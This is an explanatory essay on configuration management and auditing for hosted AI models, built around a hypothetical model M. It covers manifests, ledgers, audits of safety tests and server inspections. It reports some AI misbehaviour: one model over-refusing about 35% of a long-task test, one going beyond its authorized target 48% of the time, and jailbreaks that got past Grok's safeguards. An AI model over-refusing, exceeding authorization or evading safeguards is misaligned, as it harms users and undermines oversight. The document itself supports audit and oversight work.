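Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small open models with copies whose weights were rounded to 4 bits, or sixteen possible values per weight. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at its original precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The lower rate may not be an improvement, because in an exploratory comparison the 4-bit copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style was also 5.7 percentage points higher.

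In another test, Kaya started each reply with a few words of compliance and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction here, and the share of its replies with harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, as classified by another model. Based on Kaya's own labels, the estimated rise was larger, at about 19 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

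The 8-bit copies showed no significant change in their rates of harmful or compliant answers, which is mildly reassuring for M. Most of their replies were still worded differently from the originals, so an auditor should not expect identical text even from an equally safe copy.

The manifest needs to list each copy's conversion method as well as its number of bits, not just "4-bit". The popular Q4_K_M format produced no significant shift in Llama or Qwen2.5, but another format with the same number of bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5. Kaya traced the shifts to the specific rounding errors in each copy and concluded that each copy has to be compared with its original.

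Averages across models can hide these effects. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in one small Qwen2.5 model and fell by 15.2 in a slightly larger one. Both studies used models far smaller than those of frontier developers, where the shifts may differ in size, but the results are still a good reason to test the copy that users will get.

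Precision can also change without affecting the weights, so an auditor who compares only the hashes of the weights would miss the change. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) reduced the precision of the cache in eleven models and left the weights unchanged. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 3% worse, so an operator who monitored only perplexity would probably have missed the problem. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, a Qwen model complied with 30.3% of the requests it had previously refused when the cache used one 8-bit format, and 7.1% when it used another.

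### How detailed the list should be

A manifest with too few items has the same weakness as GM's unchanged part number. If M's manifest had only one line, "M, version 1", the developer could replace the filter or reduce the precision of the cache without changing the manifest.

A manifest can also be too detailed. If it included each server's network address and last start time, every restart would create a new configuration, and a service with thousands of servers might go through hundreds in a day. On paper, the safety tests would apply to almost none of them, although nothing relevant had changed. Users already see something like this with OpenAI's backend identifier, which took at least 37 values under each of the six model names that Ristea and Mavroudis tracked for two months. Outsiders cannot tell which of those changes, if any, affected safety.

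Ristea and Mavroudis define the set of configurations relative to a class of claims, and call a resolution unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. On this approach, M's manifest can leave out server addresses, because they could not plausibly affect whether the model helps with a weapon. The date in the system prompt changes every day, but the developer can hash the template and describe the rule for filling in the date. Kaya fixed the date in Llama's template so that runs would be comparable.

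People do not always know in advance which changes are material. Many engineers, for example, would have thought the precision of the cache affected only cost and speed. It is safer to include an item when its effect is uncertain and remove it later if tests show it makes no difference.

A hash tree makes a longer list easier to manage. The developer could put the weights, prompts, filters and other items that might affect behavior in one branch, and routine operating details in another. A restart would change the overall root but not the root of the behavior branch, so safety claims could refer to that branch. If the service deliberately uses alternatives, such as M's two types of chip, the manifest can list each as approved if the developer has tested it. However, if a tenth of users are trying out a new filter, the version they use needs its own manifest.

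## Recording which version served whom, and when

A manifest describes one configuration, but a hosted model goes through many, and several may be running at once. If a user complains about an answer from last Tuesday, the developer has to find out which manifest applied to it. Status accounting is the part of configuration management that makes this possible.

### What the defense records contain

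Under the Department of Defense's 2001 handbook, people should be able to look up any unit by serial number and find its as-designed, as-built, as-delivered and as-modified (also called "as-maintained") configurations.

For each of the ten radars that a contractor delivered with a substitute part, the as-designed record lists the original part, because the variance left the approved drawings unchanged. The as-built and as-delivered records list the substitute. If a repair depot fits a different power supply to one of the radars two years later, its as-modified record lists that change. For software, the handbook adds a record of the as-tested configuration on any date, so an official could find out years later exactly what the contractor had tested in a given month.

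The records also track each change from request through approval to installation. An approved change applies to a stated range of units, which the handbook calls its effectivity. The range can include units in production and units already in use, which usually get the change at different times. If the government approves a new power supply for 200 radars and depots have fitted 140, the records should identify the 60 that still have the old one. They should also show what work would bring any unit up to date or return it to an earlier configuration.

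These records give the number and status of a drawing or test report, and the document itself stays in a repository. A ledger for an AI model can work the same way, with short rows that refer to manifests and test reports.

### A ledger for model M

Each row of the ledger below links one configuration of M to a period, a share of traffic, an approved change and the evidence the developer relied on. C1 is the configuration in M's manifest, C2 has a new safety filter, and C3 has the new filter and a shorter system prompt.

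| Configuration | In service (UTC) | Traffic | Approved change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 June 00:00 to 9 June 10:00 | All users | CR-30, release | Full safety tests of C1 |
| C2 | 9 June 10:00 to 11 June 10:00 | 10% of users in every region | CR-31, gradual rollout | Filter and refusal tests of C2 |
| C2 | 11 June 10:00 to 16 June 09:00 | All users | CR-31, full rollout | Same tests, plus two days of monitoring |
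| C3 | 16 June 09:00 to 18 June 14:20 | Half of US chatbot users | CR-34, A/B test | Refusal tests of C3, in English only |
| C1 | 18 June 14:20 onward | All users | CR-35, emergency rollback | Full safety tests of C1 |

An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The sample leaves out the rows for users who stayed on C1 during the rollout and those who stayed on C2 during the A/B test. In a complete ledger, the shares in each region add up to 100% at every moment, which an auditor can easily check first.

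Staff roll back the release because they discover on 18 June that the new filter misses Portuguese requests for help with weapons. C3 has the same filter, so everyone returns to C1 and the A/B test ends early. The old test results apply again only if the engineers restore all of C1. If they restore the old filter but keep a newer version of the serving software, users get an untested combination, which needs its own row as C4.

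A rollback also takes time to reach every server. The ledger should record when the last server stopped using C2, because some users might still have been getting the faulty filter an hour after the rollback order went out.

### Why request logs are not enough

Suppose that on 20 June a user complains about a harmful answer from 15:00 on 10 June. An ordinary request log might contain the time, the account, the text and the model name. The name was M throughout the month, but on 10 June M meant C1 for most users and C2 for the rest. Resending the request on 20 June would test C1, and if C1 refused, the developer might wrongly conclude that the problem had never existed.

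The server therefore needs to stamp each log entry with the identifier of the configuration that produced the answer. The stamp is also not enough by itself, because "C2" in a log does not show what C2 contained, who approved it or whether anyone tested it. With both the stamp and the ledger, the developer can trace the answer to the new filter's trial, look up the tests behind it, and find everyone else who used C2 before the rollback. The developer can keep the stamps even after deleting the conversation text.

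Comparing the two records can also reveal errors. If the ledger gives C2 a 10% share on 10 June but 14% of that day's requests have its stamp, more users were in the trial than anyone approved. A C2 stamp dated 19 June would mean that a server had missed the rollback. The comparison works only if the stamp reflects what the server has actually loaded. If the stamp and the ledger are both copied from the same planning file, they will agree even when the server is running something else. In 2001, the Department of Defense was already describing equipment that could electronically report its own installed parts and software versions.

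### What a change record contains

Every row in the ledger refers to a change record. In the handbook, a full change proposal describes the change and the need for it, the alternatives, the testing so far, the other systems it affects and the consequences of rejecting it. It also lists the units that will get the change. A record for M's A/B test could be shorter:

| Field | Entry for CR-34 |
|---|---|
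| Reason | Find out whether a shorter system prompt speeds up answers without making them less safe |
| Items affected | System prompt template: c3b2 replaced by 7d40 |
| Class | Major, because the prompt contains safety instructions |
| Tests run | 400 harmful requests in English; none in other languages |
| Reach | Half of US chatbot users, from 16 June |
| Approver | Head of safety, 15 June |
| Variance | V-7, use of an unapproved prompt; expires 30 June |

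The developer's rules for classifying changes determine who has to approve a change and how much testing it needs. The entry on tests should include what nobody tested. For example, if the tests were only in English, the entry should say so, because some chatbot users in the United States write in Spanish.

An A/B test fits the definition of a variance well, because it covers a stated group for a limited time. The rollout of the new filter was different, because the developer intended it to become the baseline for everyone. When V-7 expires, the developer must either restore the old prompt or propose the new one as a permanent change. Without an expiry date, half of US users could stay on an experimental prompt indefinitely while the baseline listed a different one.

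The handbook asks anyone requesting a variance to explain why a permanent change would not be better and how they will prevent the problem from recurring. It treats repeated requests as a sign that the manufacturing needs correcting or the requirement is too strict. A developer that renews the same experiment three times should probably ask the same questions.

Emergencies need a faster procedure. The Department of Defense gives emergency priority to correcting a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone, and usually expects the item to come out of service in the meantime. The proposer can start with a brief message but should send the full proposal within 30 days. M's developer could likewise carry out the rollback once CR-35 lists just the reason, the configuration to restore and the approver. The rest of CR-35 should follow within days, since a service that changes every week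 could go through several more configurations in a month.

### Where existing tools stop

Many developers already keep parts of such a ledger. A model registry is a database of trained models that typically gives each one a version number and records the training run that produced it. The team can often attach a label such as "production" to a version and later move it to another. Unless the registry keeps the label's history, it cannot show which version was in production on 10 June. Prompts, filters and routing rules may also be in separate systems, each with its own version numbers. Logging tools record individual requests, but they can tag a request with its full configuration only if that configuration already has an identifier.

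OpenAI's API responses could include a backend identifier called system_fingerprint, which is close to a version stamp. Ristea and Mavroudis tracked it using the same account, prompt and settings throughout, yet they received 223 different values for one model name. No single value accounted for more than 18.8% of any model name's responses.

The values did contain some information. The general name gpt-4o and the dated name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 values, which fits OpenAI's statement that the general name pointed to the August snapshot. But OpenAI has not published what each value stands for, so customers could not use a saved value to look up a configuration. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

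### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Ristea and Mavroudis left open which version produced the images and which one was the fix. Later official findings partly answer that question.

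The fullest timeline is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published in June. People could reach Grok through a chatbot inside X, an account called @Grok that replied in public threads, or a standalone app and website. In July 2025, xAI replaced its image model, Aurora, with Grok Imagine on all three. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, and the misuse grew over the following days. On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualized images of identifiable people and limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other two on 14 January.

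This suggests that a new set of weights did not cause the surge. Grok Imagine had been in service for about five months, and the change just before the surge was a button. The fixes xAI described were also mainly changes to the serving stack, such as blocked requests and refined filters. But the findings contain no identifiers for the configurations before and after each fix, and no information about whether xAI also changed the weights.

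The button does not fully explain the surge either, because it sent users to the standalone website, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the problem occurred mainly on X, through @Grok. The companies blamed users who had found innocuous-sounding words that got around the safeguards. Daily counts of requests by surface and configuration would help show how much each factor contributed.

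It is also hard to tell how well the fixes worked. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January, and in close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop probably came before the second block, but the first block and the subscription limit both began on 8 January, and by then users may also have been asking for different things. X reported that violations had fallen by about half, but the Commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had been halved. xAI gave no figures on the effect of its measures on the standalone service. A ledger would have given investigators definite periods and configurations to compare, though someone would still have had to identify and count the harmful images.

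Between 8 and 14 January, three surfaces shared the name Grok, but only one had the new block. Anyone who tested @Grok on 10 January and found the problem solved could not assume it was also solved in the app.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's "functionalities" and sent the Commission a report before deploying them, but did not identify a model version. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) described the case as still undecided on 3 December and noted that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom narrowed it to duties on illegal content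 and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The Canadian findings show a mismatch between what X assessed and what it offered. X had done a privacy assessment of Aurora but did not add Grok Imagine to it until March 2026, about eight months after Grok Imagine replaced Aurora. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not @Grok, which it regarded as just another way to reach existing services. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because @Grok's images in public threads were visible to others by default, while images from the other two surfaces stayed private unless the user shared a link. In a ledger like M's, the row for July 2025 would have listed Grok Imagine next to an assessment of Aurora.

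## Functional audit: linking each safety test to the released version

In M's ledger, the evidence for configuration C1 is "Full safety tests of C1". A functional audit checks whether that entry is accurate. The auditor lists the safety claims that the developer made at release, finds the test behind each claim, and works out which configuration produced the result. The auditor can then accept the result as evidence about C1, ask the developer to repeat the test, or limit what the developer may conclude from the result.

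### An audit of M's safety claims

A verification matrix for an AI model needs an extra column, for the configuration that the testers used. Part of the one for M, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Claim at release | Evidence | Configuration tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot refuses at least 95% of harmful requests | Refused 970 of 1,000 | C1, through the chatbot | Accept |
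| API refuses at least 95% of harmful requests | Same test | C1, through the chatbot | Repeat through the API |
| Filter catches at least 99% of weapons requests | Caught 496 of 500 | Filter 19e6, blocking at scores above 0.7 | Repeat at 0.8 |
| Outside testers found no reliable jailbreak | Two weeks of attempts | 16-bit weights d20f, with C1's filter | Qualify |
| M is worse than specialists at planning virus experiments | M scored 0.38, specialists 0.60 | April snapshot 41be, refusals and filter removed | Qualify |

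The chatbot result is easy to accept, because the test ran on the released configuration and the developer had set the 95% requirement in advance. It does not cover the API, which omits the system prompt. In a real example of this difference, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chatbot improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A chatbot result would therefore overstate how well the model handles such requests through the API.

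M's filter test used the right filter with the wrong setting. The released filter blocks requests that score above 0.8. The tested version had a lower limit, so it would have stopped some requests that the released filter lets through. The test is easy to repeat. If the developer saved the filter's scores for the 500 requests, it only has to count how many are above 0.8.

The outside testers worked with the 16-bit weights, but users get the 8-bit copy. Rounding the weights can change how a model responds to jailbreaks, so the developer should claim only that the testers found no reliable jailbreak in the 16-bit version. The developer might be able to extend that claim to the 8-bit copy if the testers' most promising attacks don't work reliably on it either.

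The auditor also looks for claims that have no evidence. If the developer advertises M for use in Portuguese but ran every test in English, the matrix has no evidence for that claim, even if every test matches the released version.

### What stands in for a specification

M's developer wrote down the model's refusal requirement before testing. If a developer has not written such requirements, an auditor can look for a substitute in the developer's safety framework, system card or safety case.

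A safety framework is a company's published policy on the most severe risks. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

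If a model crosses such a threshold, the developer has to add protections, but the model does not fail as a radar would if it missed its specified range. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, so for that threshold the auditor mainly has to check the evidence for the protections, which include real-time filters, access controls and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic decided that the model does not reach CB-2, so for that threshold the evidence about the model's abilities matters more.

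Anthropic sets numerical thresholds for some individual tests. For example, it considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But no set score defines CB-2 itself, and Anthropic's decision rests on judgments such as whether the model has enough original ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next version also stayed below CB-2, but wanted to know what higher score would have crossed it, as an auditor would.

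A numerical threshold can be hard to apply too. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, by the time version 5.2 came out in November, the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the new model was still below the threshold. The estimate cannot settle the disagreement because its range includes values both below and above a doubling.

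OpenAI's framework has levels called High and Critical. The contents list of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has separate headings for the evaluations used to assess each level of biological ability and for "additional informational assessments". This is a useful start on a verification matrix because it separates tests that bear on a decision from tests that only provide background.

For behavior that no threshold covers, the auditor can use the claims in the system card, many of which are comparisons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that Astra performed on par with or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's main set of challenging safety prompts. An auditor can check that claim, but the older model then becomes part of the specification and needs its own identifier. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions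 of those models and may differ from the figures at launch.

A more basic weakness of using system-card claims as requirements is that the developer writes them after seeing the results, so it can respond to a disappointing result by making a milder claim. An audit against the card can find false or unsupported statements, but it will rarely find that a model failed.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. M's developer might argue that M will not help an amateur build a weapon because the model refuses most requests, the filter catches most of the rest, and staff ban accounts that keep trying. This structure helps an auditor, who can give each narrower claim its own row in the matrix.

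It also exposes mismatches that separate test results can hide. The refusal rate might come from one snapshot and the filter's catch rate from tests with another, in which case nobody has tested the combination the argument relies on. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to AI systems that modify themselves, asking whether the evidence of improvement, preserved constraints and effective oversight concerns the same evolving system.

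With any of these substitutes, the developer sets the requirements for its own model. No buyer has approved them in advance, so an auditor can confirm that the evidence supports the developer's claims but has no agreed basis for objecting that the claims are too weak.

### Reasons to test a different version

Developers often have good reasons to test something other than the released configuration. One reason is that some tests take a long time to arrange and run. Anthropic's biology evaluations for Mythos 5.1 included sessions with outside experts and an exercise in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Waiting for the final snapshot before arranging such tests would delay the release, so developers start with an earlier snapshot while training continues.

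Refusals are another reason developers test a version other than the one they release. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on a virology test however much it knows, but someone who gets around the refusals can use that knowledge. Developers therefore make "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an early helpful-only version.

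Outside testers may get yet another version of the model. Anthropic gives them various iterations, with the training against harmful behavior, without it, or both. Some test results also come from a limited release. OpenAI published a system card for a preview of GPT-5.6 and planned to update the card when the models became generally available. This resembles a defense audit done in stages, provided someone checks at the end which preview results still apply.

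OpenAI ran its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without the system-level safeguards, such as filters, that surround the model in production, to see whether the model's own behavior was good enough. But it ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. The card therefore contains results for at least two configurations, and an auditor has to note which one each result describes.

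### When a test on one version can cover another

A test on a more dangerous version can be good evidence about a safer one. If M's helpful-only snapshot cannot plan a virus experiment, the released model probably cannot either. The auditor needs an argument for that "probably", and it has three steps. Let R be the released configuration, T the tested one and D the true level of a dangerous ability. S(T) is the score that T got, m is a margin for testers failing to bring out everything T can do, and τ is the threshold. The developer wants to show that D(R) is below τ, and it can do so if

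D(R) ≤ D(T) ≤ S(T) + m < τ.

The last step is arithmetic. M's snapshot scored 0.38, so adding the 0.10 margin gives an upper estimate of 0.48, well below the specialists' 0.60. The middle step depends on how hard the testers tried, including whether they gave the model good tools and enough time.

The first step, D(R) ≤ D(T), is about configurations. It would fail if M learned more biology after April, or if the released version could search the web and the tested one could not. The developer could check for the first problem by giving both versions harmless biology questions, which neither would refuse. Scores of 71% for the snapshot and 72% for the release would be reassuring. If the release scored 85%, the developer should make a new helpful-only version from the final weights and repeat the test. The auditor should leave the result qualified until the developer has either shown that the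 scores are similar or repeated the test.

If nobody can supply such an argument, the developer has a mismatch, even if it chose the tested version in good faith. It also matters whether the difference makes the test stricter or easier. Removing a filter from the tested version should make a test of harmful behavior stricter, because a filter can only block content, but removing web search could make the same test easier to pass.

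Anthropic's CB-2 decision shows how hard the first step can be with a real model. In the expert sessions, participants generally used an early helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic describes as "representative", the same word the Air Force used for prototypes in 1971. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, which means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. They also saw it make errors of scale, present guesses as figures and return to the same design no matter how they prompted it.

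Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 partly because of weaknesses like these, but acknowledged that they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the released Mythos 5.1 could be better than the tested version at the things the decision depends on, and D(R) ≤ D(T) would be false for those qualities.

Other evidence makes this less worrying. Anthropic saw some of the same weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 itself and ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final version. It also applied the expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous model, despite its decision on CB-2. An auditor could reasonably qualify the expert ratings and ask for a few sessions with the final snapshot on scientific problems it does not refuse.

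Developers sometimes test several snapshots and report the highest score. This is cautious when the test measures a dangerous ability. If three snapshots score 0.41, 0.47 and 0.44 and the last one is released, reporting 0.47 slightly overstates the danger. For a refusal rate, the cautious figure is the lowest, and reporting the highest would be misleading. If the snapshots had refusal rates of 93%, 97% and 94%, the developer would report 97% when the released model's rate was 94%.

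### The test setup as part of the configuration

Testers run a model in a harness, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model its tools and limits how long it can work. Suppose M solves 100% of the puzzles in a reasoning test with a harness its developer adapted for it, and 70% with the standard harness.

Both scores would be correct, and neither would be the score of M alone. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, but if the test measured a dangerous ability, the higher score would matter more for safety, because a determined user with API access might build a similar setup. A manifest that identified only the weights could not explain the 30-point gap. Leaving out the setup also makes a published score harder to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, an abstract reasoning test from the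 ARC Prize Foundation, as 99.9% in a sentence that did not mention a harness.

Small changes to a test harness can change which model scores higher. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test to support the reasoning settings of newer models. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and they could not have changed the verdict because all four scores were far above the human expert average of 0.221. But a shift of that size could decide whether a model close to a limit passes.

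A test can also be run with the wrong settings. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because the original runs were misconfigured, not because the model had changed.

A hosted service can switch models during a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, when outside evaluators ran it. Fable 5 flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The service recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who saved only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with another model's work.

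The evaluators therefore reported two sets of results, one for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and one that also included the tasks Opus 4.8 helped with. An auditor should use the combined results to check claims about what customers get, and the results for Fable 5 alone to check claims about the model itself. The Fable 5 results leave out the tasks that triggered the switch, which could be unusually hard or easy.

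### Scores from versions that nobody released

In two cases from 2025, readers applied a test result to the wrong version of a model. Both cases involved tests of general ability rather than safety, but readers could misapply a safety result in the same way.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as downloadable weights and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but Meta's announcement said it came from an "experimental chat version", which was different from the downloadable one. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to appeal to voters. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

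Meta had disclosed the difference in a few words that many readers missed, but it had no reason to think that the result carried over to the released version. The right audit verdict was to repeat the test, which LMArena did.

The other case involved OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and the original ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles with colored grids. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, which scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and ARC Prize measured 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that every setting used less computing than the preview had.

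The December results were accurate for the preview, which could solve the puzzles. After announcing the model, OpenAI kept working on it for four months and released the result under the same name. Such a score can mislead readers about the released version even if nobody is dishonest.

For a dangerous ability, a gap in this direction would be safer than the reverse, because the tested version was stronger than the released one. Repeating the Llama case in safety testing would be more worrying, because a developer could tune one version to do well on refusal tests and release another. The published refusal rate would then be too favorable.

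### How system cards identify the tested version

Recent system cards vary in how much they help an auditor. The table compares five. The entries for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Abraham and Bucknall.

| Card | Name for the tested model | What an auditor would need to follow up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Final released snapshot | Some dangerous-ability scores are the highest from several snapshots, including some without safeguards |
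| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Final snapshot of one or the other, unless stated | Expert sessions and several automated biology scores used an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main | Which dated snapshot each name meant |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Which safeguards were on in each test, and which version of GPT-6 Astra took it |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Which snapshot the name meant |

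Anthropic's approach comes closest to what an audit needs. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its API names have referred to fixed snapshots, so a reader of the Opus 4.7 card can call the model used in most of the tests. The exceptions in that card are cautious, for the reason given above, but a reader cannot reproduce a score from an internal snapshot that Anthropic never offered.

The newer card is complicated further because Anthropic sells the same weights under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. Anthropic calls them two "configurations" of one model and promises to say which one it tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) continues this arrangement.

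The card for the 5.1 models also has an inconsistency that an auditor would report. In the summary of the chapter on severe risks, Anthropic writes that "All the evaluations in this section were run on the final snapshot", but a few pages later it explains that several biology scores came from the earlier helpful-only version. The later passage is more specific and presumably correct, so anyone who read only the summary would attribute those scores to the wrong configuration.

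OpenAI's GPT-5 card covers many tests but does not link its labels to the dated versions that customers can request, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, uses the same kind of label. The GPT-6 Astra card more clearly describes the conditions of each test, such as whether production safeguards were on.

The launch announcement for Astra was less careful. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in one test, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence does not specify whether Astra was also tested without production safeguards. An auditor would have to confirm that both models ran under the same conditions before attributing the difference to the models themselves.

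OpenAI also issues addenda when it updates a model. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum, dated October 29, 2026, for an update to GPT-6 Luna. The date shows readers roughly when the name began to refer to the updated model, which helps them decide which document to use. That decision would be easier if each document also included the identifier of the snapshot it covered.

According to Abraham and Bucknall, Google's Gemini 3 Pro card identifies the model by the name of its product line. The card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports changes in refusal rates from Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison requires two fixed versions, but a product name does not specify a fixed version. On Google's cloud platform, some Gemini names automatically move to the latest stable version.

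System cards change after publication, so an auditor should record the card's date as well as the model's version. Some corrections change which model or configuration a piece of evidence is linked to. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the reasoning setting reported for one result. Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards, so a reader who trusted the original labels would have linked those figures to the wrong safeguards.

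## Physical audit: inspecting the running service from inside

The configuration used in a safety test can match the approved one exactly while some of the servers run something else. An auditor needs access to the developer's systems to check for this.

### A random inspection of M's servers

Suppose M runs on 2,000 servers and the ledger lists C1 for all of them. The auditor first compares the list of servers with the traffic records, because a server missing from the list cannot be sampled. The auditor then freezes the list, draws servers at random, and inspects them before anyone has time to change them.

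On each server, the auditor hashes the weights, the tokenizer, the filter model and the serving code. The auditor also exports the system prompt, the filter's blocking score, the routing rules and the precision settings, and compares everything with the manifest.

Weights are hard to check by hash once a server has loaded them. Serving software often splits them across several chips and rearranges the numbers for speed, so the bytes in memory differ from the bytes in the files even if every number is right. One solution is to load the approved files on a clean machine of the same type and compare its memory with that of the sampled servers. Hashing the files on a server's disk is easier, but it only shows what the server would load at its next restart.

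An inspection of 300 servers might produce these invented findings:

| Item | Manifest | Found | Servers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's blocking score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4 | Discrepancy: restore 0.8 and trace the affected requests |
| Cache precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | 3, all with the newer chip | Discrepancy: restore 16-bit, or test and approve 8-bit |
| Routing | Rule set 14 | An extra rule sends overflow traffic to an older model | 300 | Discrepancy: remove the rule, or record and test it |
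| Error logs | Not listed | More detailed than usual | 11 | Comment |

The number of servers to inspect depends on how rare an error the auditor wants to find. If a fraction f of the servers is wrong, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong server is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the servers are wrong, the auditor needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The formula assumes that the auditor might draw the same server twice. If the auditor draws from M's 2,000 servers without repeats, 277 checks are enough. The auditor needs only 29 checks if 10% of the servers are wrong, but about 3,000 if 0.1% of a very large fleet is wrong.

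A clean sample of 300 does not prove that the fleet is clean. If M had a dozen misconfigured servers, the sample would miss all of them about one time in seven. Errors also tend to cluster, as with the cache setting on the newer chip. If only 5% of M's servers have that chip, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them, so the auditor should sample each chip type separately. Because the configuration can change within hours, a few unannounced inspections during the year are better than one large inspection on a known date.

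The auditor should also try the rebuild that defense auditors use for software. According to M's manifest, converter 2.1 made the 8-bit weights from the 16-bit original, so running the converter again should give the same hash. The hashes can differ even when nobody has done anything wrong. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 quantized models and found none with a record of the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used to make it. For four of the sources, the researchers repeated the conversion from the published information and could not reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files. M's developer should record those details during conversion, because they may be impossible to recover later.

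### Voting machines and slot machines

Regulators of voting machines and slot machines already compare software in the field with an approved version.

In the United States, the federal Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems. An accredited laboratory compiles the reviewed source code in a controlled "trusted build" and records the hashes. Election officials can later hash the software on their own machines and compare the results with the recorded hashes.

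Certification does little if nobody makes that comparison. In 2003, an audit for California's secretary of state found that all 17 counties using Diebold's voting systems were running software the state had not certified. The comparison can also go wrong. In 2020, Brian Mechler, an examiner for Texas, reported that a hash-checking script from the manufacturer ES&S could indicate a match when it should have reported a failure. An auditor of M should therefore test the checking tool on a file known to be wrong.

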